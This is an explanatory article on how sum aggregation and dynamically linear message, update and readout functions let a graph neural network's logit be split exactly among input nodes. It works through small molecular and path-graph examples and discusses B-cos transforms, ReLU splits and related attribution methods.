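# How sum aggregation and linear message and update functions let a graph neural network's prediction be split exactly among its nodes

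## Graph neural networks and what it means to split a prediction among nodes

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of objects, called nodes, and the connections between them. Researchers use GNNs to screen molecules for antibiotic activity, recommend products, forecast the weather and analyse data from particle physics. A GNN returns one or a few numbers for each input, and people who act on these predictions often want to know which parts of the graph produced them. For some GNNs, every node can be given one number so that the numbers add up exactly to the prediction. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026), a preprint posted in May, gives conditions that guarantee this. The network combines neighbouring nodes by summing, and each function it applies is equivalent, for a given input, to multiplying by a matrix with no constant added.

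### Graphs, messages and the readout

A graph has nodes and edges, and a GNN receives it as two arrays. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node, and row $x_i$ lists the features of node $i$. The adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges: $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. In a molecule the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. Ethanol, without its hydrogens (which chemists often leave out of such graphs), is a chain of three nodes: carbon, carbon, oxygen. If the features record only the element, with (1, 0) for carbon and (0, 1) for oxygen, then

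$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Most GNNs process this input by message passing, a layer-by-layer scheme in which each node collects vectors from its neighbours and updates its own vector. The general formulation comes from Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, who showed that at least eight existing models were instances of it. In the slightly simpler notation of Groß and colleagues, one layer computes

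$$x_i' = \Psi\Big(x_i,\; \bigoplus_j A_{ij}\,\Phi(x_j)\Big).$$

The message function $\Phi$ transforms the vector of each neighbour $j$. The aggregation $\bigoplus$ combines the results into a single vector, and the factor $A_{ij}$ excludes nodes that are not neighbours. The update function $\Psi$ then computes the node's new vector from its old one and the aggregated message. In most models, $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are small neural networks with trainable weights.

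The aggregation must give the same result regardless of the order of the neighbours, because the numbering of the atoms in a molecule is arbitrary. Sums, means, maximums and attention-weighted sums (whose weights the network computes from the nodes' vectors) all have this property. Gilmer and colleagues defined the aggregation as a sum, but later work treats it as a design choice.

After one layer, a node's vector depends on its immediate neighbours, and each further layer extends this reach by one step. The final step, the readout, turns the node vectors into a prediction. For a property of the whole graph, it usually sums the vectors over all nodes and applies one more function before or after the sum. In a classification task, the result is a logit for each class, a raw score that a fixed formula converts into a probability. In a network with two classes and one logit, a logit of 0 corresponds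 to a probability of 50% and a logit of 1 to about 73%. Because the conversion is nonlinear, converting numbers that add up to the logit does not give numbers that add up to the probability, so one splits the logit instead.

### The easy case: a linear model

In a linear model with no constant term, $y = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_px_p$, each term $w_ix_i$ is the contribution of input $i$, and the contributions add up to $y$. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, give this as the reason people generally regard linear models as interpretable. Practitioners also routinely debug linear models by inspecting the products of coefficients and feature values to see what caused an odd output, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observe in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

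A GNN can also be linear. For example, its message function can pass vectors on unchanged, its aggregation can sum them, and its update can add a node's own vector to that sum. After one such layer on ethanol, the first carbon has the vector (2, 0), the second carbon (2, 1) and the oxygen (1, 1). If the readout scores each vector as minus the first entry plus three times the second, the scores are −2, 1 and 2, and the readout adds them to get a logit of 1.

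Those three scores add up to the logit, but they don't show how much each input atom contributed, because they belong to the vectors after message passing, in which the atoms have mixed. The second carbon scores 1 only because the oxygen next to it has added to its vector. In their survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) make the same criticism of an early method that measures the importance of input nodes from their final vectors, and they call its underlying assumption heuristic and possibly false.

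Splitting the logit among the atoms as they entered the network requires tracing each atom's features forward. The first carbon's features reach the readout by two routes, through its own new vector and through its neighbour's. Each route carries −1, so this carbon contributes −2. The second carbon has three routes and contributes −3. The oxygen has two routes that carry 3 each, so it contributes 6. The total is again 1. The two carbons have identical features but different contributions because they sit at different places in the graph.

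### Nonlinear networks and dynamic linearity

A network that could only compute linear functions would be of little use, so the message, update and readout functions normally contain something nonlinear. The output then no longer splits into obvious terms. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which rises from 0 to 1 when the input changes from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Their own method, integrated gradients, attributes the whole rise to $x_1$. Shapley–Shubik, a rule from the economics of cost sharing, attributes half to each variable. Both splits add up to the full rise, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either "somewhat subjective".

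Some nonlinear functions nevertheless stay close to the linear case. The commonest nonlinear unit in neural networks, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. That is the same as multiplying the input by 1 or by 0:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = g(x)\,x, \qquad g(x) = 1 \text{ if } x > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The multiplier $g(x)$ depends on the input, but for a given input it is a fixed number, so $g(x)\,x$ is a term like those of a linear model. A function $f$ is dynamically linear if it can be written as $f(x) = W(x)\,x$, where the matrix $W(x)$ may depend on the input $x$ and no constant is added. This condition is weak, because any function that returns zero for a zero input meets it. Some matrix always maps $x$ to $f(x)$. The definition becomes informative when a particular matrix is chosen. In a network built from dynamically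 linear layers, each layer applies a specific matrix to the vector it receives, and the product of these matrices is the matrix for the whole network. The entries of this product are the dynamic weights.

If the readout in the ethanol example applies a ReLU to each atom's score before adding the scores, the first carbon's score of −2 becomes 0, the other two don't change, and the logit becomes 3. Only routes that end at the second carbon or the oxygen still contribute to the logit.

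| Atom | Score before ReLU | Multiplier | Contribution without ReLU | Contribution with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First carbon | −2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Second carbon | 1 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Oxygen | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 1 | | 1 | 3 |

In general, one writes all the node features one after another as a single long vector $x$, so that a logit is $y = W(X, A)\,x$ with one dynamic weight for each feature of each node. For ethanol the six weights are (−1, 3), (−2, 6) and (−2, 6), two per atom. The contribution of node $i$ is the sum over its features of feature times weight,

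$$s_i = \sum_k W_{(i,k)}(X, A)\,x_{ik}, \qquad y = \sum_i s_i.$$

The formula holds for every input, but a different molecule would produce different multipliers and hence different weights.

Contributions are complete if they add up exactly to the output, or to the difference between the output and the network's output for a stated reference input, called the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that every attribution needs a baseline, because crediting a cause implicitly involves a comparison with a situation in which that cause is absent. Here the baseline is usually the same graph with all node features set to zero. It keeps the molecule's bonds, but its atoms have no element, so it does not represent a real molecule. For a dynamically linear network, the output at this baseline is zero, so the two definitions of completeness are equivalent.

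Biases, the constants that most networks add inside their layers, can leave part of the output that can't be assigned to any input. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1)$ returns 1 when $x$ is 0, and no multiple of zero equals 1. At $x = 2$ it returns 3, of which 2 comes from the input and 1 from the bias. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, point out that most ReLU networks have such a remainder, and they leave biases out of their own image classifiers so that the input contributions add up to the full output.

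A complete split can still be hard to interpret. ReLU networks without biases allow a complete split, but according to Böhle and colleagues, the resulting contributions do not seem to represent well what the network has learnt. Groß and colleagues therefore build their GNNs from B-cos transforms, which are bias-free units that respond strongly only when the input points in nearly the same direction as the unit's weights.

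### Why people want a split, and the alternative

One use of splitting a prediction among nodes is to catch a network that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) labelled molecules by rules they had made up, so they knew which features a network should use. One rule required a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring (three common chemical groups). On molecules held back from training, a GNN scored 0.995 at separating positives from negatives, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers split a prediction among the atoms, they found credit on ring atoms that should not have received any. They altered those atoms and moved the amine one carbon further away. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but the predicted probability fell from 0.97 to 0.20. Testing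 had not revealed the problem because the test molecules shared the biases of the training molecules.

Scientists also hope to learn about the subject matter itself. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a review of AI methods against drug-resistant infections, describes how Wong and colleagues searched for the molecular substructures responsible for a GNN's predictions and found a new structural class of antibiotics, which worked against resistant bacteria in infected mice. They had the same goal, though they searched over substructures instead of splitting the predictions exactly.

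Explanations of this sort can be after-the-fact or built-in. An after-the-fact method explains the predictions of a finished network, while a built-in explanation follows from the network's design. Researchers don't use consistent terms for this distinction. Yuan and colleagues use "interpretable" only for models that explain themselves and "explainable" for black boxes that need outside help, while Groß and colleagues call their built-in method "inherently explainable".

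The best-known after-the-fact explanation method for graphs is GNNExplainer (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019). It gives every edge an adjustable number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the adjacency matrix by these numbers, which can reduce an edge's influence. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers to keep the predicted class probable, while a penalty favours a small explanation. The edges with high values at the end form the explanatory subgraph, and a similar mask can pick out features. Each prediction needs its own optimisation, and the resulting numbers do not add up to the logit or to anything else. Groß and colleagues object that such methods need careful tuning and can be fragile, citing *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) for the fragility.

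Splitting a dynamically linear network's prediction requires no fitting. The matrices that produced the prediction also produce the contributions, which can be recovered with one backward pass, the same routine used in training. Integrated gradients, the after-the-fact method that McCloskey and colleagues used, also gives attributions that are complete in principle. But a dynamically linear network's split comes from the matrices it actually applied to this input, with no optimisation or averaging over other inputs.

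Ying and colleagues raised a doubt that applies to any such sum. In some tasks, an edge matters only if another path closes a cycle with it, and they argue that no simple combination of individual contributions can then capture the joint effect. In the ethanol example, the logit is 3 and the oxygen contributes 6. Setting the oxygen's features to zero makes all three scores negative, so the ReLUs output 0 and the logit falls by only 3, to 0. The split was exact but did not predict this change. Someone who builds or audits such a network therefore needs to know which message functions, update functions and aggregations allow an exact split, and what they can conclude from the resulting numbers.

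## Why the prediction splits exactly under sum aggregation

Groß and colleagues prove that a GNN's prediction splits exactly among its nodes if the message, update and readout functions are dynamically linear and the aggregation is a weighted sum. They start with a single node that collects messages from its neighbours, extend the result from layer to layer by induction, and end with the readout.

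In a small example, three nodes are connected in a row, 1–2–3, and have the numbers 1, −2 and 3 as their features. In the first layer, every node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own and applies a ReLU without a bias. Node 1 gets 1 − 2 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Node 2 gets 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 and node 3 gets −2 + 3 = 1, and the ReLU leaves both unchanged. The second layer repeats the addition on the new numbers (0, 2, 1), without a ReLU, and produces (2, 3, 3). The readout adds these up to get a logit of 8.

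This is a stripped-down version of the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), on which Groß and colleagues base their models. One GIN layer computes

$$x_i^{(k)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,x_i^{(k-1)} + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} x_j^{(k-1)}\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of neighbours of node $i$, MLP is a small neural network, and $\epsilon$ is a number that gives extra weight to the node's own vector. In the example, $\epsilon$ is 0, the first MLP is a single ReLU and the second does nothing.

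### A function of a weighted sum

When a node updates itself, it applies one function to a sum of other functions' outputs. Let $f$ and $g$ be dynamically linear, so that $f(s) = W_f(s)\,s$ and $g(x) = W_g(x)\,x$. According to Lemma 1 of the proof, the function

$$h(x_1, \dots, x_n) = f\Big(\sum_{j} \alpha_j\, g(x_j)\Big)$$

is then dynamically linear too, for any real numbers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$. Its input is the long vector $\tilde{x}$ that lists $x_1$ to $x_n$ one after another.

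To see why, replace each $g(x_j)$ by $W_g(x_j)\,x_j$. Multiplying by $\alpha_j$ only rescales the matrix, so the sum inside the brackets is

$$s = \sum_j \alpha_j W_g(x_j)\,x_j.$$

The function $f$ multiplies $s$ by the matrix $W_f(s)$, and multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each of its terms. Hence

$$h = W_f(s)\,\big[\,\alpha_1 W_g(x_1)\;\; \cdots\;\; \alpha_n W_g(x_n)\,\big]\;\tilde{x}.$$

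Everything in front of $\tilde{x}$ is a single matrix, whose entries are known numbers once the input is known.

In the first layer of the example, $g$ passes each number on unchanged and $f$ is the ReLU. At node 2 the sum is 2, so the ReLU multiplies it by 1 and the matrix is the row (1, 1, 1). At node 1 the sum is −1, so the ReLU multiplies it by 0 and the row is (0, 0, 0).

The lemma holds even when $f$ of a sum differs from the sum of the $f$'s. The ReLU would give 1 + 0 + 3 = 4 if applied separately to the three numbers that arrive at node 2, but it gives 2 when applied to their sum. The sum determines a single multiplier, which applies to every term. Here the positive numbers outweigh node 2's own −2, so the multiplier is 1 and the −2 passes through the ReLU in full.

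The proof uses the dynamic linearity of $g$ to keep constants out of the sum. If $g$ returned $W_g(x)\,x + b$, then $s$ would contain an extra $b\sum_j \alpha_j$ that doesn't come from any node's features. The same condition on $f$ excludes a constant added afterwards. Because $s$ is a sum, $W_f(s)$ acts on each neighbour's term separately. The $\alpha_j$ must be given by the graph, so a mean qualifies, with each $\alpha_j$ equal to one over the number of neighbours. Attention weights need a separate argument because the network computes them from the features.

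Constants such as biases can leave part of the prediction unattributed. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *GOAt*, expand ReLU networks into sums of products of features, edges, weights and ReLU multipliers. One of their examples is a graph convolutional network (GCN), a GNN that rescales neighbours' vectors according to how many connections the nodes have and then adds them. For a GCN with three layers and a two-layer classifier, the expansion has six groups of terms. Only one group contains the node features, and each of the other five starts from a different bias. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, warn that biases can also leave a significant part of the prediction unattributed when they expand it in terms of edges.

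### From one layer to the next

Proposition 1 extends the lemma to every node vector in the network. For each node $i$ and each layer $k$,

$$x_i^{(k)} = W_i^{(k)}(X, A)\,x,$$

where $x$ lists the input features of all nodes. Before the first layer this is trivial, because node $i$'s vector consists of its own features and the matrix only has to pick them out of $x$. In the example, these matrices are the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

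Now suppose that the claim holds after layer $k$. The message from node $j$ is $\Phi(x_j^{(k)}) = W_\Phi(x_j^{(k)})\,W_j^{(k)}x$, because $\Phi$ is dynamically linear and $x_j^{(k)}$ already has the required form. Node $i$ adds up these messages with the weights $A_{ij}$, and by Lemma 1 the result $z_i$ is again a matrix times $x$. The update function then receives two vectors, the node's old vector and $z_i$, so it has to be dynamically linear in the pair. In other words, it computes $P_i\,x_i^{(k)} + Q_i\,z_i$, where the matrices $P_i$ and $Q_i$ may depend on both vectors. Substituting gives the matrix for the next layer:

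$$W_i^{(k+1)} = P_i\,W_i^{(k)} + Q_i \sum_j A_{ij}\,W_\Phi\big(x_j^{(k)}\big)\,W_j^{(k)}.$$

Since the claim holds before the first layer and carries over from each layer to the next, it holds throughout the network.

For the three-node path, the formula adds the node's row to its neighbours' rows, then multiplies the sum by the ReLU's 1 or 0.

| Node | Before layer one | After layer one | After layer two |
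|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 2) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 2) |

Multiplying the rows in the last column by the features (1, −2, 3) reproduces the node values 2, 3 and 3. Node 1's row is all zeros after layer one, but it has nonzero entries after layer two because node 2 passes on what it collected in layer one, including node 1's own feature.

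### The readout

The last step in classifying each node is a dynamically linear readout $\Theta$, which multiplies the node's final vector by one more matrix. For a prediction about the whole graph, the network can add up the final vectors and then apply $\Theta$. Lemma 1 applies again, with all weights equal to 1, $\Theta$ as $f$, and the identity as $g$.

In the example, $\Theta$ changes nothing either, so the dynamic weights of the logit are the sum of the three final rows, (1, 1, 1) + (1, 2, 2) + (1, 2, 2) = (3, 5, 5). Multiplying each weight by its feature gives the contributions:

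$$3\cdot 1 + 5\cdot(-2) + 5\cdot 3 = 3 - 10 + 15 = 8.$$

At one point in the proof, Groß and colleagues call the node vectors "linear" in the input features, which is true only in the dynamic sense. If node 2's feature were −0.5 instead of −2, node 1's first sum would be 0.5 and would pass through the ReLU unchanged. The weights would change to (5, 7, 5) and the logit to 5 − 3.5 + 15 = 16.5, whereas the old weights would give 15.5.

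### Weights as counts of walks

The weights 3, 5 and 5 count walks. A walk here is a sequence of nodes with one step per layer. Each step either follows an edge or stays at the same node, because every node also adds its own number. Without the ReLU, a node's weight would be the number of two-step walks that start there, which is 5 for node 1, 7 for node 2 and 5 for node 3. The ReLU sets node 1 to zero after the first layer, which removes the four walks that are at node 1 after one step: 1–1–1, 1–1–2, 2–1–1 and 2–1–2. Two of these start at node 1 and two at node 2, so the remaining weights are 3, 5 and 5.

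In *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) use the same decomposition to study which nodes influence which. For networks that average over neighbours, they write the derivative of one node's final vector with respect to another node's input as a sum over walks, whose terms ReLUs switch on or off. In a ReLU network without biases, these derivatives are the dynamic weights, except where the input to a ReLU is exactly zero. If every walk is active with the same probability, the expected influence of one node on another matches the chance that a random walk starting at one ends at the other. They report that trained GCNs come close to this pattern.

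*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption for networks that sum. If each ReLU is active independently and with the same probability, the network behaves on average like the linear network with the same weights. This leaves out that a ReLU blocks only negative sums. In the path example, the logit without the ReLU would be 5 − 14 + 15 = 6, so multiplying the first layer's results by random zeros and ones could give at most 6 on average. The real logit is 8, because the ReLU blocked a −1 at node 1 that would have entered the logit twice. Counting all walks therefore gives a rough idea of which nodes the graph's shape favours, but an exact split needs the multipliers for the particular input.

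In a realistic network the weights are not whole-number counts. Each node has a vector, so a walk carries a product of matrices, and He and colleagues write the derivative as the sum of these products. For bias-free ReLU layers, the part of the dynamic weights that leads from node $j$ to node $i$ is

$$\sum_{\text{walks } j \to i}\; D^{(L)}W^{(L)} \cdots D^{(1)}W^{(1)},$$

where $W^{(k)}$ is the trained weight matrix of layer $k$ and $D^{(k)}$ is a diagonal matrix with the multipliers, 0 or 1, at the node that the walk has reached. A walk may be open for some units and closed for others, and its product may have negative entries.

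Each walk can be split further into paths through single units. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) does this for ordinary ReLU networks without a graph. The output is a sum over the paths on which every unit is active, and each path contributes its input times the weights along it. With biases, each path also carries a constant, as in the expansion in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025). Listing all paths quickly becomes impractical. The smaller GINs of Groß and colleagues have three layers with 64 units per node, so even with one set of units per layer, each walk would contain 64³ = 262,144 paths for every input feature. Multiplying the matrices sums over all the paths without listing them. In a B-cos network the multipliers are fractions between 0 and 1, so a poorly aligned unit weakens a walk where a ReLU would block it.

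### Where the signal starts and where the network reads it out

The final node values 2, 3 and 3 also add up to 8. They are a second exact split of the same logit, and people easily confuse it with the first. The contributions 3, −10 and 15 divide the logit by source node, the node whose features started the signal. The values 2, 3 and 3 divide it by readout node, where the signal has arrived when the network reads it. Multiplying every entry of the three final rows by its feature shows both splits at once:

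| Read out at | Started at node 1 | Started at node 2 | Started at node 3 | Readout total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Node 2 | 1 | −4 | 6 | 3 |
| Node 3 | 1 | −4 | 6 | 3 |
| Source total | 3 | −10 | 15 | 8 |

The two splits can give the same node opposite signs. Node 2 has the lowest source contribution, −10, but its readout value is 3, because most of what arrives there comes from node 3. Colouring the graph by readout values would show three nodes that all support the prediction about equally, while colouring it by source contributions would show strong support from node 3 and strong opposition from node 2.

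Both splits exist in the models that Groß and colleagues tested, which apply the readout to each node before summing:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i \Theta\big(x_i^{(L)}\big).$$

Lemma 1 also covers this order, with $\Theta$ as $g$ and the identity function as $f$. The terms of the sum are the readout-node split, and they add up to the logit whatever function $\Theta$ is. Groß and colleagues point out that their conventional ReLU networks, which use the same kind of readout, also have explicit node-level contributions, though nonlinear ones. The readout-node split remains exact with biases, because each constant stays with the node where the network added it. Lemma 1 and Proposition 1 are needed only to trace the logit back to the input features. Groß and colleagues use the source-node split for their explanations.

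If the network pools first, a dynamically linear $\Theta$ still allows a readout-node split, because its matrix multiplies each node's final vector separately. But that matrix depends on the pooled vector, and so on the whole graph. If the readout is applied first, a node's readout value depends only on the nodes within reach of its message passing. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses this sort of locality to compute exact Shapley values, which divide a prediction using a method from game theory. If pooling and the output layer are linear, the complexity of this computation depends only on these local regions.

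Class activation mapping (CAM), an early method that Yuan and colleagues criticise for judging input nodes by their final vectors, scores readout nodes. It multiplies each node's final vector by the output weights for a class. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) describes the resulting map as each node's contribution to the network's decision, which a reader could easily take to mean the contribution of that node's features. The paper's version of CAM also applies a ReLU, which removes any negative scores, so the remaining scores need not add up to the class score. To interpret a graph coloured by node scores, a reader therefore needs to know whether the scores come from the input features or the final vectors.

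Schnake and colleagues have a different reservation, which is that source-node splits credit the prediction to the features in the first layer, and so may capture a node's importance there but miss its importance in later layers. In the path example, node 2 is also the main relay. Its value after layer one is 2, and the second layer sends this value to all three nodes, so 6 of the 8 units of the logit pass through node 2 after layer one. The other 2 pass through node 3 and none through node 1. This gives a third exact split, (0, 6, 2), in which node 2 is the most important node. Schnake and colleagues respond by scoring whole walks instead of nodes. Source contributions are still the right numbers for finding which atoms' features led to a prediction, although node 3's 15, like the oxygen's 6 in ethanol, does not predict the effect of deleting the node.

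### Sufficient conditions

Proposition 1 gives conditions that guarantee an exact split, and a builder can check them one function at a time without running the network. It does not show that every network with an exact split meets them. Groß and colleagues make a stronger claim in their discussion of limitations, writing that dynamic linearity "requires linear aggregation combined with B-cos-only message and update functions". Their proof doesn't support this, and the logit in the path example splits exactly without any B-cos transform.

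The conditions also apply to each function separately, but completeness is a property of the whole network and can hold even when individual functions don't meet them. Suppose the first layer of the example added 1 to each of its results and the second layer subtracted 1 from every number before using it. Neither layer would be dynamically linear, since each would return a nonzero result for an input of zeros, but the constants would cancel and the logit would still be 3 − 10 + 15. The aggregation doesn't have to be a sum either. A maximum over neighbours multiplies the number it selects by 1 and the rest by 0, just as a ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0.

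## Choosing the message and update functions

Proposition 1 holds for any dynamically linear message and update functions. All of them give contributions that add up to the logit, so the choice between them depends on what the network can learn and how informative the contributions are to a reader. Groß and colleagues chose B-cos transforms. The main alternatives are plain linear functions and ReLUs without biases.

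A toy task shows the differences. Each molecule has two bonded atoms, which can be carbon (1, 0) or oxygen (0, 1), and the network must identify the molecule that contains both elements. After one round in which each atom adds its neighbour's vector to its own, both atoms in a molecule have the same vector: (2, 0) in carbon–carbon, (0, 2) in oxygen–oxygen and (1, 1) in carbon–oxygen.

### Linear functions

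If every function multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, the whole network is one fixed matrix for a given graph. When each of $L$ layers adds the neighbours' vectors to the node's own and multiplies the result by a weight matrix, and the readout sums over nodes, the logit is

$$y = \sum_i c_i\,(w \cdot x_i).$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of $L$-step walks that start at node $i$, and $w$ is the product of all the trained matrices. An analyst can read $w$ once, as a list of feature scores, and use it for every graph, because only the walk counts change. Setting a node's features to zero lowers the logit by exactly that node's contribution.

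The drawback is that the trained matrices multiply out to a single $w$, so extra layers lengthen the walks but add no new kinds of function. In the toy task both atoms have the same walk count $c$, so if carbon scores $a$ and oxygen $b$, the three logits are $2ca$, $2cb$ and $c(a+b)$. The mixed molecule's logit is always the average of the other two, so no training can raise it above both. When Groß and colleagues set their exponent $B$ to 1, which makes the updates "effectively linear", predictions were poor on three of four datasets. They attributed this to lower expressive power. Still, where a linear network is accurate enough, it is easier to explain than any of the alternatives.

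### ReLU and MaxOut units without biases

A single ReLU solves the toy task. If an atom's summed vector is $(c, o)$, then $c - \mathrm{ReLU}(c - o)$ is the smaller of the two entries, which is 0 in the pure molecules and 1 in the mixed one. Summing over both atoms gives a logit of 0 for each pure molecule and 2 for the mixed one.

A MaxOut unit similarly computes two linear responses with two weight vectors and returns the larger. For the input (3, 4) and the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the responses are 3 and 4, so the unit returns 4 and its dynamic weights are (0, 1). *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) points out that a ReLU is the special case in which one of the weight vectors is zero. Smooth activation functions also qualify if they return zero at zero. For example, the SiLU, $x\,\sigma(x)$, multiplies its input by $\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped sigmoid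 function. The sigmoid on its own does not qualify, because it returns 0.5 at zero.

All these units give exact contributions, but the contributions can be odd. In the mixed molecule, the toy network's ReLU receives $1 - 1 = 0$ and outputs 0, so only the $c$ term remains. Carbon therefore contributes 2 and oxygen 0. A network that computes $o - \mathrm{ReLU}(o - c)$ gives the same output as the toy network for every molecule, but here its split assigns 2 to oxygen and 0 to carbon. Neither split suggests that the network responds to the combination of carbon and oxygen. The splits differ only when $c$ and $o$ are equal, but this happens easily when features are made of zeros and ones.

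A more common problem can occur even without ties. Suppose one feature measures a signal plus some background, and another measures only the background. A network can recover the signal with the weights (1, −1). For the input (5, 4), the contributions are 5 and −4, which add up to the correct signal of 1, but the second feature gets a large negative contribution although it contains no signal. Böhle and colleagues cite earlier work that makes the same point about linear and piecewise-linear classifiers, whose weights need not resemble the relevant signal when inputs contain distractors, such as the background of a photograph. The weights describe how the classifier separates the classes, and it may do this largely by cancelling out the distractors.

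The 0-or-1 multipliers of ReLUs can also make explanations unstable. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, observe that a small change in the input can abruptly remove or restore whole parts of an explanation. They leave the trained network unchanged but use multipliers between 0 and 1 when tracing the output back to the input. On three pretrained image networks, replacing gradients with their backward rules improved measures of explanation quality in 46 of 60 comparisons. Ordinary training may therefore produce more coherent weights than the exact ReLU split reveals. But with softened multipliers, the contributions no longer add up exactly to the prediction. For example, if a ReLU received −1 and returned 0, a multiplier of 0.3 would assign a contribution of −0.3 to an input that added nothing to the output. The sum is exact only if the network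 also uses the soft multipliers to compute the prediction.

### The B-cos transform

B-cos transforms do this. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) introduced them for image classifiers in *B-cos Networks*, and noted that a 2018 paper had already tried an equivalent of the $B = 2$ version to improve performance rather than interpretability.

An ordinary unit without a bias computes $w \cdot x$, which equals $\|w\|\,\|x\|\cos(x, w)$: the lengths of the two vectors times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos unit rescales the weight vector to length 1, written $\hat{w}$, and raises the size of the cosine to a power $B \geq 1$:

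$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \|x\|\;|\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B}\;\mathrm{sgn}\big(\cos(x, \hat{w})\big).$$

The sign function sgn restores the sign that the absolute value removed. A nonzero cosine is its absolute value times its sign, and $\|x\|\cos(x, \hat{w})$ is just $\hat{w} \cdot x$, so the formula becomes

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \big(|\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}\,\hat{w}\big) \cdot x.$$

The expression in brackets is the unit's dynamic weight vector, which is the trained weight vector multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the input matches that vector. In a layer of such units, these dynamic weight vectors are the rows of the layer's matrix.

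Take $x = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{w} = (1, 0)$. The input has length 5 and the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6.

| $B$ | Multiplier | Dynamic weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.36 | (0.36, 0) | 1.08 |

Since a cosine never exceeds 1, the output can't exceed $\|x\|$, which is 5 here. It reaches 5 only if the weight vector points in the direction of the input, as (0.6, 0.8) does. The multiplier is then 1 for every $B$, and the two features contribute 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. In an aligned unit, each feature's share is proportional to the square of its value, so the features with the largest magnitudes get the most credit and none gets a negative amount.

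The unit that subtracts the background has weights proportional to (1, −1). With the input (5, 4) and $B = 2$, a B-cos unit with these weights returns 0.08, while a unit aligned with the input would return 6.4. A B-cos network therefore gains little from units that cancel large features against each other. This makes its contributions easier to read, but it also makes it harder for the network to learn a class that depends on a small difference between two large features.

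In the toy task, a unit with weights proportional to (1, 1) and $B = 2$ returns 1 for (2, 0), 1 for (0, 2) and 1.41 for (1, 1). The three logits are 2, 2 and 2.83, so a threshold between 2 and 2.83 separates the mixed molecule from the other two. With $B = 1$, all three logits are 2.83. The exponent alone supplies the nonlinearity, so B-cos networks can work without activation functions. In the mixed molecule, carbon and oxygen contribute 1.41 each, which is more sensible than either of the ReLU splits because the unit responds to the pair.

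*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) states that if $B$ is large and the output is not negligible, the weights are aligned with the input. This is only roughly true at the values of $B$ people use. A linear unit reaches at least half of its maximum output when the angle between weights and input is at most 60°. The limit is 45° for $B = 2$, the main setting of Groß and colleagues, and about 37° for $B = 3$.

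The extra normalising and scaling made training and inference up to 60% slower in the 2022 implementation. The multipliers also shrink the signal at every layer, and Böhle and colleagues found that at higher $B$ the outputs shrank to zero, which hindered training. In their nine-layer image network they therefore multiplied every layer's output by a constant, about 89 for $B = 2$, and scaled the final output down again. Constant factors preserve dynamic linearity, so the same remedy is available for a deep B-cos GNN that fails to train.

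### Why training should align the weights

The formula suppresses the output of misaligned units, but only training can produce aligned ones. Böhle and colleagues train with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. This loss falls as the correct class's logit rises and the other logits drop. It never quite reaches zero, so a larger logit for the correct class would always lower it further. Each unit's output has an upper limit, so the network's output does too. The network can reach its limit only if every unit reaches its own, which requires alignment. Lowering the loss should therefore turn the weights towards patterns in the input that are typical of the class. A larger $B$ strengthens this effect because it further reduces the output of misaligned units.

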